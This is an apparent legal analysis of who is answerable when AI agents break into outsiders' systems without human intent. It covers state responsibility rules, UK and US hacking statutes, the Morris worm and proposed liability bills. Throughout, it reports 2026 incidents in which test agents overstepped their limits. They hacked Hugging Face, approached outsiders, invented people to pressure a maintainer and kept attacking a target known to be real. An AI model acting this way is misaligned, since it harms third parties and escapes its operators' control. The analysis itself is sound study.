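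Buchan discusses Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits the use of force between states. The article does not mention causation, but Buchan infers a causal requirement from the rule's concern with effects such as death and destruction, and from what governments have said about cyber operations. Denmark, Estonia and the Czech Republic ask whether an operation "results in" force. The United States has asked whether it "proximately" does so. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that were intended or reasonably expected. These statements are about cyber operations in general, not AI, but they are good evidence that governments expect some causal test.

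The test has a factual part and a legal part. The factual part is met if the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct, which will nearly always be true when a state deploys an AI system. The legal part is met if the harm is close enough to the conduct for responsibility to be fair. Courts have used several standards to decide this, and Buchan favours reasonable foreseeability, meaning that a reasonable state in the same position would have expected these effects. Under this standard, a state whose surveillance drone crashes abroad in a storm is responsible for the damage if forecasters had predicted the storm, but not if the drone crashes in freak weather after a good forecast.

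Foreseeability differs from negligence because a state that took every reasonable precaution is still in breach if a reasonable state would have expected the harm to occur anyway. Buchan gives the example of a state that plants an AI cyber weapon in the isolated network of a nuclear plant. A technician accidentally releases it onto the internet, where it harms other countries. Even if the state tried hard to confine the weapon, its escape was foreseeable, so the technician's mistake does not break the chain of causation. A hacker's attack on the system might break the chain if the method was unprecedented and the system had been thoroughly tested.

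Buchan considered software that a state has designed only to copy data secretly, but that learns to delete data or shut down networks to serve its goal. He doubted that technology had reached this point. The incidents of summer 2026 have brought the example closer to reality, although the models in those tests already had hacking skills, which their operators were measuring. Buchan proposed that states should not deploy a system unless they are reasonably confident about what it will do, and that a state that deploys one without that confidence should be responsible for any force that results.

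That is a proposal about what the law should be, and it creates a problem for his own standard. Buchan rejects strict liability, under which a state would answer for everything its operation caused in fact, because he thinks it goes too far. But when even a system's developers cannot predict its behaviour, their ignorance makes almost any harm foreseeable, and his standard becomes hard to distinguish from strict liability. Perhaps that is the right result, since a government that releases a system it does not understand has chosen to take the risk and the hospital has not.

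Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, reaches a similar position by starting from the difficulty of proving intentions. He argues that if no one can reconstruct why a system acted, lawyers should look at effects, causation and foreseeability instead of states of mind. In his view, a state that chooses to develop, acquire or deploy AI cyber capabilities takes on responsibility for the reasonably foreseeable consequences. He cites Stuxnet, which spread beyond the systems it was reportedly designed to attack. Marques presents this as a general principle of state responsibility, but his evidence is narrower. Most of his examples of what governments accept come from the law on the use of force, and the ILC Articles deliberately leave such standards to each individual rule.

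### One launch, different rules

Each rule sets its own conditions, so the same launch can breach one rule and not another. For the prohibition on the use of force, Buchan thinks intention is unnecessary, but he acknowledges that most writers on the subject disagree, and that the few who have looked at the point closely generally require an intention to use force against the state that was hit.

They argue over the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in which an American aircrew relied on an outdated map. Several writers note that China did not specifically accuse the United States of breaching the ban on force, and infer that a mistake of this kind is not a breach. Buchan replies that China called the bombing a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the UN Charter. The record gives him some support, but governments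 do not always choose legal terms carefully in angry Security Council speeches. If the majority is right, a state may not breach Article 2(4) when its AI system attacks a country the operators never had in mind, even though the launch was unquestionably the state's act.

Many intrusions would not count as force anyway. According to Buchan, deleting data or disabling networks can be serious enough to count, but merely placing software with attack capabilities in another country's systems is not. For a quiet theft of data, a government would invoke other rules, such as the principle of non-intervention, which prohibits coercing another state in its own affairs. Some scholars think coercion must be intentional. If so, an agent that steals data to get the answers to a test would be unlikely to coerce anyone, and the claim would again fail even though the theft had been attributed to a state.

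Lawyers have a comparable disagreement about mistaken attacks in wartime. Some hold that the rules on targeting tacitly allow honest and reasonable mistakes, which could help a state whose drone has misidentified a bus. Gaeta thinks that such mistakes make no difference under many of the rules, including the ban on attacking civilians.

Buchan's arrangement, which treats causation as part of breach, is better than Boutin's, which treats it as part of attribution. Under Boutin's, a weak causal link means that the state has not acted, so the claimant loses on every rule that depends on that act. Under Buchan's, a weak link defeats only the claims that require a strong one, and the claimant can still argue that the same officials broke a different obligation. Buchan's arrangement also follows Article 2, which lists attribution and breach as separate elements. It is the better choice, however,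 only if the inquiry keeps the Commission's requirement that the event be sufficiently connected to what people did.

### Hiding behind the software

Gaeta also rejects doubts about attribution because governments might use them. States already disclose little about how they conduct military operations, so outsiders find it hard to establish whether an attack was lawful. AI adds a second "black box", because even the user may be unable to explain why the system struck a particular target. A state could then argue that an unlawful attack was not attributable to it because nobody could explain or predict what the software did. Gaeta finds it unacceptable even to hypothesise that such an attack might not be an act of the state, and calls the suggestion a "dangerous intellectual exercise".

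The danger is real, although a bad consequence does not prove a legal argument wrong. Boutin's position, taken as a whole, does not give a state this defence for any weapon that now exists, because when the operator has no real influence, she looks to the officials who deployed the system. A government's lawyers might still quote only what she says about the operator.

Gaeta's approach blocks the defence only at the stage of attribution. A state could concede that the launch was its act and plead at the next stage that the harm was unforeseeable, citing the same opaque software. It might also invoke *force majeure*, the rule that excuses a state when events beyond its control make it impossible to comply, though Gaeta doubts that a state could easily meet the strict conditions. Buchan and Marques give the best answer to the plea of unforeseeability, which is that a state that deploys a system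 without adequate testing or supervision cannot rely on its own ignorance of what the system would do.

The hospital's government would have considerable evidence to support its case. AISI had given the agents an open connection and no rule against approaching outsiders. The first stray action came four days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. One of the models AISI was running was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in that intrusion.

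## Could the AI system itself count as an agent of the state?

The foreign government in the hospital example would have an easier case if AISI's software counted as part of the British state. Under Article 7 of the ILC Articles, a state is responsible for its organs' official acts even when they disobey orders, as Mexico was for the shooting of Caire. If the software had the same standing as the officers who shot him, the foreign government would only have to show that it was acting in an official capacity when it deleted the records, not what AISI's staff should have expected.

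This makes the agent view attractive, but lawyers who have explored it disagree about how much of it is already law. It also fits a government's own systems much better than those of private companies, and private companies ran most of the tests that went wrong in 2026.

### Pacholska's "organs or agents"

Pacholska (2022) makes the most direct proposal, in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, and she does not base it on a gap in state responsibility. Like Gaeta, she thinks that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon acts for the state. In her example, villagers run towards an army base after dark, carrying machetes to protect themselves from the fighters who have attacked their village. A fully autonomous defence system mistakes them for attackers and fires. She argues that the state is responsible under existing law because the commander, who is an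 organ of the state, was wrong to use such a system.

She worries that if the state's responsibility depends on a wrong by the commander, the commander may face discipline or prosecution. That seems unfair if the weapon had passed its legal review, was very hard to understand, and failed in conditions much like those of its tests. She therefore asks whether the weapon's conduct could be attributed to the state directly, rather than through the commander. She means only weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework and that no one can call off during an attack, and no such weapons existed when she wrote.

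Article 4 mentions only organs, but the commentary repeatedly uses the phrase "organs or agents" without defining an agent, and several arbitral awards of the early twentieth century held states responsible for wrongs that their "agents" committed. For a definition, Pacholska turns to *Reparation for Injuries*, the International Court of Justice's 1949 advisory opinion about the United Nations. The Court took an agent to be any person through whom the UN acts, meaning anyone whom a UN organ has charged with carrying out one of its functions, or with helping to do so. The person need not be a paid official or a permanent employee.

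Pacholska accepts that the judges were thinking of human beings, but sees nothing in the definition that excludes machines. She would read Article 4 as covering "organs or agents", so that a fully autonomous weapon would be an agent of the state that fields it. She considers this a fairly safe step because it leaves the foundations of the ILC Articles as they are, and because states should not find it controversial to answer for their own equipment under the rules that already govern their organs. The weapon would gain no rights, duties or moral standing. Pacholska says that this is a proposal about what the law could become, that no one has used this route in practice, and that lawyers still have to work out how the rules on organs would apply to a machine.

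The 1949 opinion gives the proposal only modest support. The Court was deciding whether the UN could claim compensation for harm to people in its service, after the murder of its mediator in Palestine, and a wide definition of "agent" protected more people. The Commission later used the same definition in its 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations, which helps Pacholska's argument. But the Court wrote of a "person", which in law can include a company but does not currently include a gun turret.

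The argument from fairness is also weaker than it looks, because a state can be responsible without anyone being at fault. A tribunal could attribute the decision to deploy the weapon to the state and leave the commander's guilt to another court. Treating the weapon as the agent would also make mistakes harder to judge. Pacholska thinks one can defend the view that an attack on civilians does not breach the rule protecting them if it rests on an honest and reasonable mistake. If the weapon were the agent, a tribunal would have to decide whether a machine can make an honest mistake, or go back to asking what the commander believed.

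### Software as an "entity"

Samuli Haataja reaches a similar result from the opposite starting point. In a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), Haataja treats autonomous software as a tool and looks for the people who used it. Haataja then imagines a government that gives its software legal personality under domestic law to disown what the software does, much as it might turn a department into a separate company.

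Haataja argues that an AI system could itself count as an agent of the state. Articles 4 and 5 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility cover entities as well as persons, and the commentary on Article 8 also refers to entities. The Commission used the term loosely, so an entity needs no particular status in domestic law. Whether it qualifies depends on its relationship with the state and the work it does. Software could therefore be a state organ under Article 4. It could fall under Article 5 if the law gave it public powers, such as the defence of government networks, or under Article 8 if it followed a programme that officials had written.

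This argument relies heavily on the vague word "entity". The commentary's examples of a "person or entity" are office holders, departments, commissions and other public bodies, all of which are people or groups of people. The Commission wanted to stop states from escaping responsibility by the way they label their institutions. That purpose supports Haataja, but it is not evidence that the Commission meant to include something with no human members.

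*Treaty-Following AI* goes further, because it argues that the existing rules may already cover software. The paper proposes that states deploy AI agents that refuse to break a chosen treaty. If such an agent breached the treaty anyway and its acts were not the state's, the other parties might have no legal complaint. A sophisticated agent might even reason that the treaty did not bind it, since it was neither a party nor an agent of one. The paper compares four ways of closing the loophole:

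- A new treaty regime for AI agents, or for all of a state's objects. States made one for space objects, whose launching state must pay for the damage they do. The paper keeps this open for the future but expects it to take too long.
- International legal personality for the agents. The paper calls this unlikely, since even companies generally lack it, and counterproductive, since it would separate the agent from the state that ought to answer for it.
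- Legal personality in domestic law, together with the status of an organ under Article 4 or of an empowered entity under Article 5. This could work, but the paper finds the personality unnecessary.
- No personality at all. The state answers because the agent depends on it completely, because it controls the agent under Article 8, or because it adopts the agent's acts under Article 11. The paper prefers this solution as the one closest to existing law.

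The obvious obstacle is that the Commission requires people to contribute "some action or omission". *Treaty-Following AI* stresses the word "some" and reads the requirement to mean that the act need not be entirely human conduct. On that reading, software can be a state agent as long as a person deployed, configured or prompted it.

The reading is possible, but it may achieve less than it seems to. If a person's decision to deploy the software meets the requirement, that decision is already the state's conduct under Article 4, and a tribunal could end its analysis there, as Gaeta would. To add anything, the reading has to make the software's later acts state conduct in their own right. The Commission's sentence does not do this, because it sets a minimum for an act of the state and gives no rule for attributing whatever else happens.

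*Treaty-Following AI* also cites a 2022 report by the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, which affirmed that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts, including any that involve such weapons. A government that regards the weapons as mere tools could also accept that statement. The report adds, in a passage Pacholska quotes, that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with the laws of war.

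### When the software disobeys

Anyone who wants to attribute the software's own acts to a state must choose which of the ILC Articles to apply, because they treat disobedience differently. Article 7 covers organs and bodies with public powers but, as Gaeta and Haataja point out, not private persons whose conduct is attributable to the state only under Article 8. Under the commentary, attribution of those persons' unauthorised conduct depends on whether it was really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. The International Law Commission added that a state giving lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully.

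The hospital's government would therefore want to call the AISI agent an organ. If the agent were only a hired outsider, Britain could reply that it had asked the agent to solve a hacking exercise, not to delete a hospital's records. Boutin's fallback for systems beyond human control was Article 8, but Article 8 helps a claimant least with those systems.

Haataja thinks the difference matters little for software, because a program cannot act contrary to its programming. On this view, even a program's surprising acts serve the goal that people gave it and are incidental to the mission. The chapter allows for unpredictable software and discusses Mayhem, which won a 2016 American contest for hacking systems that ran without human help. Mayhem's decisions about which security flaws to repair often surprised its developers.

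The argument confuses the instructions in a program's code with the instructions covered by Article 8, which are orders. Everything a program does follows from its code, much as everything a soldier does follows from the workings of a brain, but that does not mean anyone ordered it. Mačák (2016) explains in *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* that instructions under Article 8 must show that the state wanted to authorise the unlawful conduct, even if it phrased them broadly. GPT-5.6 Sol acquired its habits in a private company's training runs, and those habits reflect no decision by the British government about any hospital.

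Haataja's conclusion is more convincing when a state sets a goal and leaves the method open. Mačák notes that a state that gives deliberately vague instructions risks being held responsible for how others interpret them. If an intelligence service tells a system to obtain certain data by any means it can find, a break-in at a company the service never mentioned would probably fall within the mission. This reasoning is much harder to extend to a test in which no official wanted anything from an outsider.

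Article 7 applies only to acts in an official capacity, which is hard to judge for software. A court can ask whether a police officer who robs a shop was on police business or acting privately, but software has no private life to contrast with its work. Haataja suggests looking for signs of state authority in the computers and techniques an operation used, or in the place where the state had registered the software. The AISI agent that invented several people to pressure a project's maintainer gave no outward sign of acting for Britain, but a spy under a false name can also act officially without showing it. A better test is whether the system was using access the state had given it, for a task the state had set. Caire's killers similarly used the rank and barracks the state had given them. By that standard, AISI's agents were acting officially, while a copy running on stolen machines might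 not be.

### Systems that private companies run

Pacholska's proposal attributes a weapon's conduct to the state that fields it, so it applies only when a state has fielded the system. No state fielded the models that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running them for its own purposes, and states are not generally responsible for what private companies do. *Treaty-Following AI* largely leaves private developers aside. A claimant who wanted to treat the break-in itself as an act of the United States would have to rely on Article 5, 8 or 11.

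According to Chen and colleagues, Article 5 applies to a company only if domestic law has given it public powers, it is exercising them, and it is acting in its official capacity. The commentary gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing is the state's act but whose ticket sales are not. Haataja takes a closer example from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in which a state authorises a company to defend government networks by passive means only, and the company hacks back at an intruder. The counter-attack is the state's act because it was incidental to the defence the company was empowered to conduct.

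If the company's AI system hacked back without anyone telling it to, a court could probably reach the same result, because running the system would be part of the same public task. But the developers whose models acted in unintended ways in 2026 were testing their own products, which is closer to an ordinary commercial activity such as selling tickets.

Article 8 requires a factual link between the state and the person who acts, but that person needs no public powers. A claimant can prove the link by showing instructions, direction or control. Mačák shows from the drafting history that these are separate tests. James Crawford, a successor to Ago as Special Rapporteur, proposed the words "direction and control", and the drafting committee changed "and" to "or" so that a claimant would not have to prove both.

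Instructions are the simplest link. The state decides on an operation and gets someone outside the state to carry it out. Direction involves a continuing relationship in which the state guides a subordinate without specifying each act. Threats or inducements would be evidence of direction. Mačák gives the example of outside programmers who reportedly wrote parts of Stuxnet without knowing its overall purpose.

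Control has caused most of the argument, and the law on it comes mainly from three cases.

In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that abuses by the contras were not acts of the United States, even though it had financed, trained and equipped these rebels to fight Nicaragua's government. The Court reasoned that the contras could have committed the abuses without American control. For the abuses to count as its own acts, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which they took place.

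The UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test in *Tadić* (1999). Under this "overall control" test, a state need only support an armed group and help to organise, coordinate or plan its operations. The tribunal limited the test to organised groups with a military structure. It was also answering a different question: whether the war in Bosnia was international, which determined the rules that applied to the accused.

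In *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), the International Court kept effective control as the test for state responsibility. It added that instructions must relate to each operation in which the violations occurred. Chen and colleagues report that most courts and writers follow the Court. A minority prefer overall control for cyber operations, where states often work through deniable proxies. But many hacker groups are too loosely organised to meet even that test.

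### A system that follows no one's orders

All three links assume that somebody outside the state is doing at least roughly what the state wants. Suppose a ministry secretly hires a company to copy files from one foreign network, and the company's AI system then shuts down a power station in another country. This case favours a claimant far more than any of the real incidents do, because the state did order an operation.

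The ministry's instructions covered the copying, but whether they also covered the shutdown depends on why it happened. The *Tallinn Manual* would attribute damage in a third state to the state that authorised an attack if the malware spread there during that attack, but not if the company used the malware on a target of its own. The shutdown looks incidental to the mission if the system cut the power to get at the files, but it looks like a separate operation if the system was pursuing some other goal that no one had given it. Investigators may be unable to tell which it was.

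Direction is a worse fit, because threats and inducements are signs of subordination, and a system that disregards its own developer is not subordinate to the developer's client. Effective control fits even less well. On the account Mačák adopts, the state must be able to control how the operation begins, proceeds and ends, but this ministry may not know that a second operation exists.

*Treaty-Following AI* answers this, at least for systems that states run themselves. States control human proxies mainly by threatening consequences afterwards, such as withdrawing money or weapons. An AI agent run by a state needs the state's computers at every moment, and the state can build in a switch that stops it at once. The paper treats this as a different kind of effective control that should still count.

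This is a reasonable argument about what control should mean, but present law gives it limited support. Under the *Tallinn Manual*, as quoted by Haataja, effective control includes both the ability to make parts of the operation happen and the ability to order them to stop. A switch provides only the ability to stop them. In *Nicaragua*, the Court also looked for control that the state had actually exercised. The United States could have cut off the contras' aid, but that was not enough. When a private company runs the system, the switch belongs to the company rather than the state.

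The paper also suggests that an AI agent might be a de facto organ, a body that belongs to the state in reality though not on paper. The International Court requires "complete dependence" on the state, so that the body is merely its instrument. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that an agent's constant need for computing power would probably meet this standard. An agent that stops when the state unplugs it is dependent in one sense, but the Court's factors include whether the state exercised complete control in fact. Chen and colleagues also describe a de facto organ as having no operational autonomy, which rules out a fully autonomous system almost by definition.

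If a state controls what its software does, the instrument view already makes the result the state's act, so a claimant does not need the tests of control and dependence. A claimant needs them most when the software decides for itself, but the more it does so, the weaker the evidence of control becomes. Only the status of an organ avoids this problem, because Article 7 attributes an organ's acts to the state even when the organ disobeys instructions, but a private company's system does not have that status.

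### Adopting the act afterwards

A state can still make such an act its own by adopting it under Article 11. The leading case is *Tehran Hostages* (1980), in which militants seized the American embassy in Iran and held its staff. The International Court did not treat the initial seizure as Iran's act. Ayatollah Khomeini had urged young Iranians to step up their attacks on the United States and Israel, but, as Mačák recounts, the Court held that this general call did not authorise anyone to invade the embassy. Khomeini later announced that the occupation would continue until the United States handed over the deposed shah, and other Iranian authorities supported the occupation. The Court treated the occupation from then on as an act of Iran and the militants as its agents.

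Chen and colleagues draw strict conditions from the law on adoption. The government must speak clearly and explicitly at the highest level, and it must both identify the conduct and accept responsibility for it. Approving of the conduct or profiting from it is not enough. If a runaway system copied files from a rival state's ministry and a president called it good news, the theft would not become an act of the president's state. It probably would if the president announced that the system would stay in the ministry's network until the rival state met a demand. The *Tallinn Manual* adds the case of a government that uses its own cyber forces to protect an operation from the victim's attempts to stop it, so that the operation can continue as an act of the state.

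*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that a state might adopt an agent's acts tacitly, for instance by continuing to supply it with computing power. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement of an explicit statement. Haataja reports that, in the view of two specialists, even American officials' admissions to the press about Stuxnet would not have met that standard. After the intrusions of 2026, American officials talked about investigating the companies, which is nearly the opposite of adopting the acts.

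For software, Article 11 has an advantage over Article 8 because it refers to conduct without mentioning persons or groups, and the government's announcement supplies the human action that the Commission requires. One could still object that what a machine does is not conduct, but a state that had publicly claimed an intrusion as its own could not easily argue this.

States could also settle the matter in advance by treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* leaves open whether a government can adopt an agent's future acts under Article 11, but a treaty would not need that article, because under Article 55 special rules that states have agreed on take priority over the general ones. A treaty could therefore make each party responsible for breaches by any AI agent operating from its territory, including agents run by private developers, and the paper mentions a clause of this kind. Such a treaty would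 bind only the states that joined, and Mačák notes that states have very rarely agreed on special rules of attribution. Governments that host the largest AI companies would have the most to lose, since they would be answering for systems they neither built nor run.

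## Does anyone commit a crime when an AI system breaks in on its own?

Even if no state is responsible for a break-in, a prosecutor may look for a guilty person. Proving a person's guilt is harder than proving a claim against a state. A state can commit a wrong even if no official was at fault, and a tribunal can combine the acts of many officials to establish the state's conduct. But for most crimes, a prosecutor must prove that the same person committed a criminal act (the *actus reus*) and had a guilty state of mind (the *mens rea*).

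In the 2026 incidents, staff at the companies started the tests, but nothing suggests that any of them meant to break into an outsider's computers. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after identifying a target as real. That would be strong evidence of guilt against a human hacker, but prosecutors cannot put a model on trial.

### Britain's hacking offences

Under section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function intending to secure access to a program or data. The access must be unauthorised, and the person must know this at the time. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

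The act is easy to prove. An engineer who starts a test run causes a computer to perform a function, and that computer need not be the victim's. The intent can also be general, because section 1(2) does not require it to be directed at any particular computer or data. Someone who tells an AI agent to steal customer records from any bank it can get into is therefore guilty, even though the agent picks the bank.

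The difficulty is knowledge, because under the Act guilt depends on what a person knew when they set the computer to work. Anthropic's staff meant their models to get into a company's machine, but thought the company was fictional. OpenAI's staff learned of the attack on Hugging Face only afterwards, and AISI's staff did not expect their agents to approach outsiders.

Section 3 carries a sentence of up to ten years in prison. It applies to a person who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knows that it is unauthorised, and either intends to impair a computer or data or is reckless about doing so. Under section 3(5), doing an act includes "causing an act to be done", and whoever starts an AI agent arguably causes what it does next. HSF Kramer accepts that the phrase may cover AI agents, but points out that a prosecutor still has to identify the human conduct to which the knowledge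 or recklessness attaches. Recklessness in section 3 concerns the harm that a knowingly unauthorised act might do, so an engineer who had no idea that any such act would take place was not reckless in this sense, even if the test was careless.

Section 3ZA, the most serious offence in the Act, also requires the defendant to have known that the act was unauthorised. It covers serious damage to human welfare, the environment, a country's economy or its national security, and can carry a life sentence. Prosecutors need not show that the act was the direct or main cause of the damage, and creating a significant risk of it is enough. But a developer whose model unexpectedly shut down a power grid during a test would probably not be guilty under this section, for lack of that knowledge.

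Section 3A makes it an offence to supply a program in the belief that someone is likely to use it to commit one of these crimes. A company that sold a hacking model to a criminal gang might well be guilty. But when no person knowingly causes a model to break in, there is no underlying offence for the supplier to have expected.

### The American statute

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of Title 18 of the US Code. Four days after Anthropic's disclosure, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could be liable under the CFAA when the intruder was an AI agent.

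The basic offence is to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation and so obtain information. It protects any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce. There are three further offences for damage:

- knowingly transmitting a program, code or command and thereby intentionally causing damage
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage
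- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss, whatever the defendant expected

The transmission offence does not mention access, so a prosecutor could argue that an engineer who starts an agent knowingly transmits its commands. But the damage must be intentional. The CFAA also defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems, which does not obviously include copying files. The other two offences require intentional access.

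Courts have had little reason to examine what a defendant must know about the access itself, because human hackers rarely hack without knowing it. Kerr, in the *New York University Law Review*, observed that most unauthorised-access statutes require knowledge of both the access and the lack of authorisation. Defendants had contested the mental element only where the offence also required damage, arguing that they knew they were breaking in but meant no harm.

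Justice Department policy also requires federal prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge over these hacks under the current statute.

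### Morris and his worm

The nearest precedent dates from 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a "worm", a program that spreads from computer to computer, to show how poor network security was. He meant it to go unnoticed. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy and usually moved on if the response was yes. Morris programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven, in case other programmers set their machines to give a false yes.

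That ratio was far too high, and the worm reinfected machines much faster than Morris had expected. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed. Morris and a friend sent a warning, but it got through too late. Dealing with the worm cost individual sites between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

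Morris argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended to cause the damage as well as to gain access. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, disagreed in *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1984 Congress had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. When it rewrote the provision in 1986, it put "intentionally" before the access alone. The court concluded that someone who deliberately breaks in takes the risk of what follows.

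The court treated the worm's entries as Morris's own access, although the worm selected the individual machines and did far more than he wanted. The court's reason was that he had designed it to exploit security holes, guess passwords and enter computers where he had no account. This supports the instrument view even for self-spreading software that behaves in ways its author did not expect.

The same judgment helps the developers of 2026. The Second Circuit relied on a Senate report, according to which Congress wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Morris misjudged how much harm the break-ins would do, but OpenAI's staff did not expect a break-in at all, and that is the kind of mistake Congress meant to excuse.

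### Gaeta on the weapon that strikes the wrong target

War crimes raise the same problem. Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition at a column of tanks and it hits a bus full of civilians. Gaeta argues that the commander has performed the criminal act, which is directing an attack, even though an algorithm picked the target and then failed. She treats the fact that the victims were civilians as a circumstance of the attack. In her reading, "directing" an attack against civilians does not mean aiming at them, because the International Criminal Court's list of elements separates the attack from the identity of its victims.

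The state of mind required of the commander is still disputed, and courts have set different standards. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required an intention to attack but accepted recklessness about whether the victims were civilians. The International Criminal Court's rules require intent or awareness on both points. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, imagines a general who knows that a weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before, dismisses the warnings and sends it into a city, where it destroys a school. The general could be guilty of attacking civilians under the Yugoslavia tribunal's approach. A conviction would be much harder at the International Criminal Court, which has generally required the accused to have a high degree of certainty about the outcome.

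Gaeta's argument applies fairly well to the act element of hacking, because starting the run corresponds to the launch. It applies much less well to the mental element, because the commander meant to attack somebody and AISI's staff did not. Anthropic's staff come closest to the commander's position, because they told the models to attack a company and were mistaken about whether it was real. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness about civilians, but neither the British nor the American hacking statute accepts recklessness about authorisation. If they did, the failure to check that the test machines were offline might be enough for a charge.

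The people who built the weapon are usually less likely to be guilty of a crime than the people who used it. Gaeta thinks programmers ordinarily cannot commit war crimes through a system's failure, because they work in peacetime and without a link to any particular conflict. In the 2026 tests, by contrast, the developer was usually also the user.

### What a prosecutor could still try

A person who sends an unwitting child into a shop to steal is guilty of theft, because the law treats the child as the thief's innocent agent. Several writers would treat AI systems the same way. Coco objects that an AI system is simply an instrument, not a person acting like one, so whoever uses it commits the crime directly. Coco admits that this distinction makes little difference. On either account the prosecutor must prove that the human being had the state of mind the crime requires, so the doctrine applies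 to a criminal who sets an AI agent loose but not to a developer whose agent does something unintended.

However, intention does not always mean purpose. Coco notes that in international criminal law, some writers would infer intention where the user was virtually certain of the unlawful result. A prosecutor could try the same argument with repeated tests. In AISI's exercise, agents strayed in ten of 122 runs. If AISI repeated all 122 runs unchanged, and each carried the same independent risk, the chance that no agent would stray would be less than one in 30,000. Section 1 does not require an intention to enter any particular computer, which helps the argument. But not everything those agents did was unauthorised access, and a court might refuse to infer intention from a forecast about a hundred or so runs.

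Recklessness fits the facts better. It generally means seeing a substantial and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that Senator Hawley called OpenAI's decision to keep testing after it had detected problems reckless. Tucker reports that Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was reckless in testing its agents. If Zweiback meant the CFAA, recklessness will not be enough, because under that statute it matters only after an intentional break-in. Even under a broader law, a prosecutor would have to show that particular people foresaw harm to outsiders. OpenAI's staff added restrictions before resuming the tests, which is evidence that they saw a risk, but also that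 they thought they had dealt with it.

Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, went further in an interview with Johnson, arguing that after the first few incidents no company can say it did not know what its models might do, so another would be at least "knowing". This stretches the word, because knowing that a model sometimes breaks into systems is awareness of a risk, while the Justice Department's policy requires awareness of the facts that made the particular access unauthorised.

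Other crimes require a less culpable state of mind. Vehicular homicide, for example, does not require an intention to kill. Gaeta recounts the case of a Tesla driver whose car, running on Autopilot, went through a red light near Los Angeles in 2019 and killed two people. A court convicted the driver, who was supposed to be supervising the system. If an AI agent's intrusion ever causes a death, prosecutors may find homicide easier to prove than hacking.

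A person can also commit a crime by doing nothing, but only if they have a legal duty to act. Coco's example is a user who realises that an AI system is causing unlawful harm, has a duty to stop it and deliberately lets it run. None of the published accounts describes anyone doing that. OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue in June, but there is no sign that they knew of an attack on an outsider. Jack Nelson, a software company's security chief, compared the developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison fits a negligence claim better than a hacking charge, which requires that someone intentionally gained or caused access.

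### Charging the company

The CFAA applies to corporations as well as individuals, but a corporation has no mind of its own. According to Gaeta, theories of corporate crime either attribute to the company what people did and intended on its behalf, or base its guilt on bad organisation. Under the first approach, a prosecutor still needs a guilty employee, who is harder to find in a large project because one engineer may know about an alert, another about the network and a third about the model's training. The second approach requires an offence that makes bad organisation criminal, and the hacking statutes do not create one.

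Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators on 30 September that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI's incident, they would read like an indictment containing a confession. The exercise shows how closely the agents' behaviour matches the criminal act, but it assumes that software can supply the intent a human employee would have had. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that even if an agent intends something, it will be hard to attribute that intention to the company. Ohm seems to see the difficulty too. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, he said that current law struggles with hacking that no human intended.

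Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a statute to fill the gap. Their bill would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacks, according to Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. According to 葉, operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

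"Should have known" is a negligence standard, and it would change the law a great deal, because the CFAA currently rules out even civil suits over negligently designed software. After the summer of 2026, hardly any leading developer could deny knowing that its agents can hack, so a trial would mostly be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. The bill faces opposition. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for regulation is at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House. Even if the bill passes, prosecutors could not use it for the break-ins that prompted it, because the Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws.

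## Who must pay when no one intended the harm?

Civil claims are easier to win than prosecutions because the claimant usually has to show only that their account is probably true, and many civil wrongs require no guilty state of mind. A company can also have to pay for a break-in even if the law doesn't treat the break-in as the company's act, because the claim can rest on something else the company did.

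British and American lawyers would consider four grounds for liability. Negligence requires that the developer itself was careless. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a worker's wrong. Product liability requires that someone supplied a defective product, and strict liability for dangerous activities requires that someone chose to carry on the activity.

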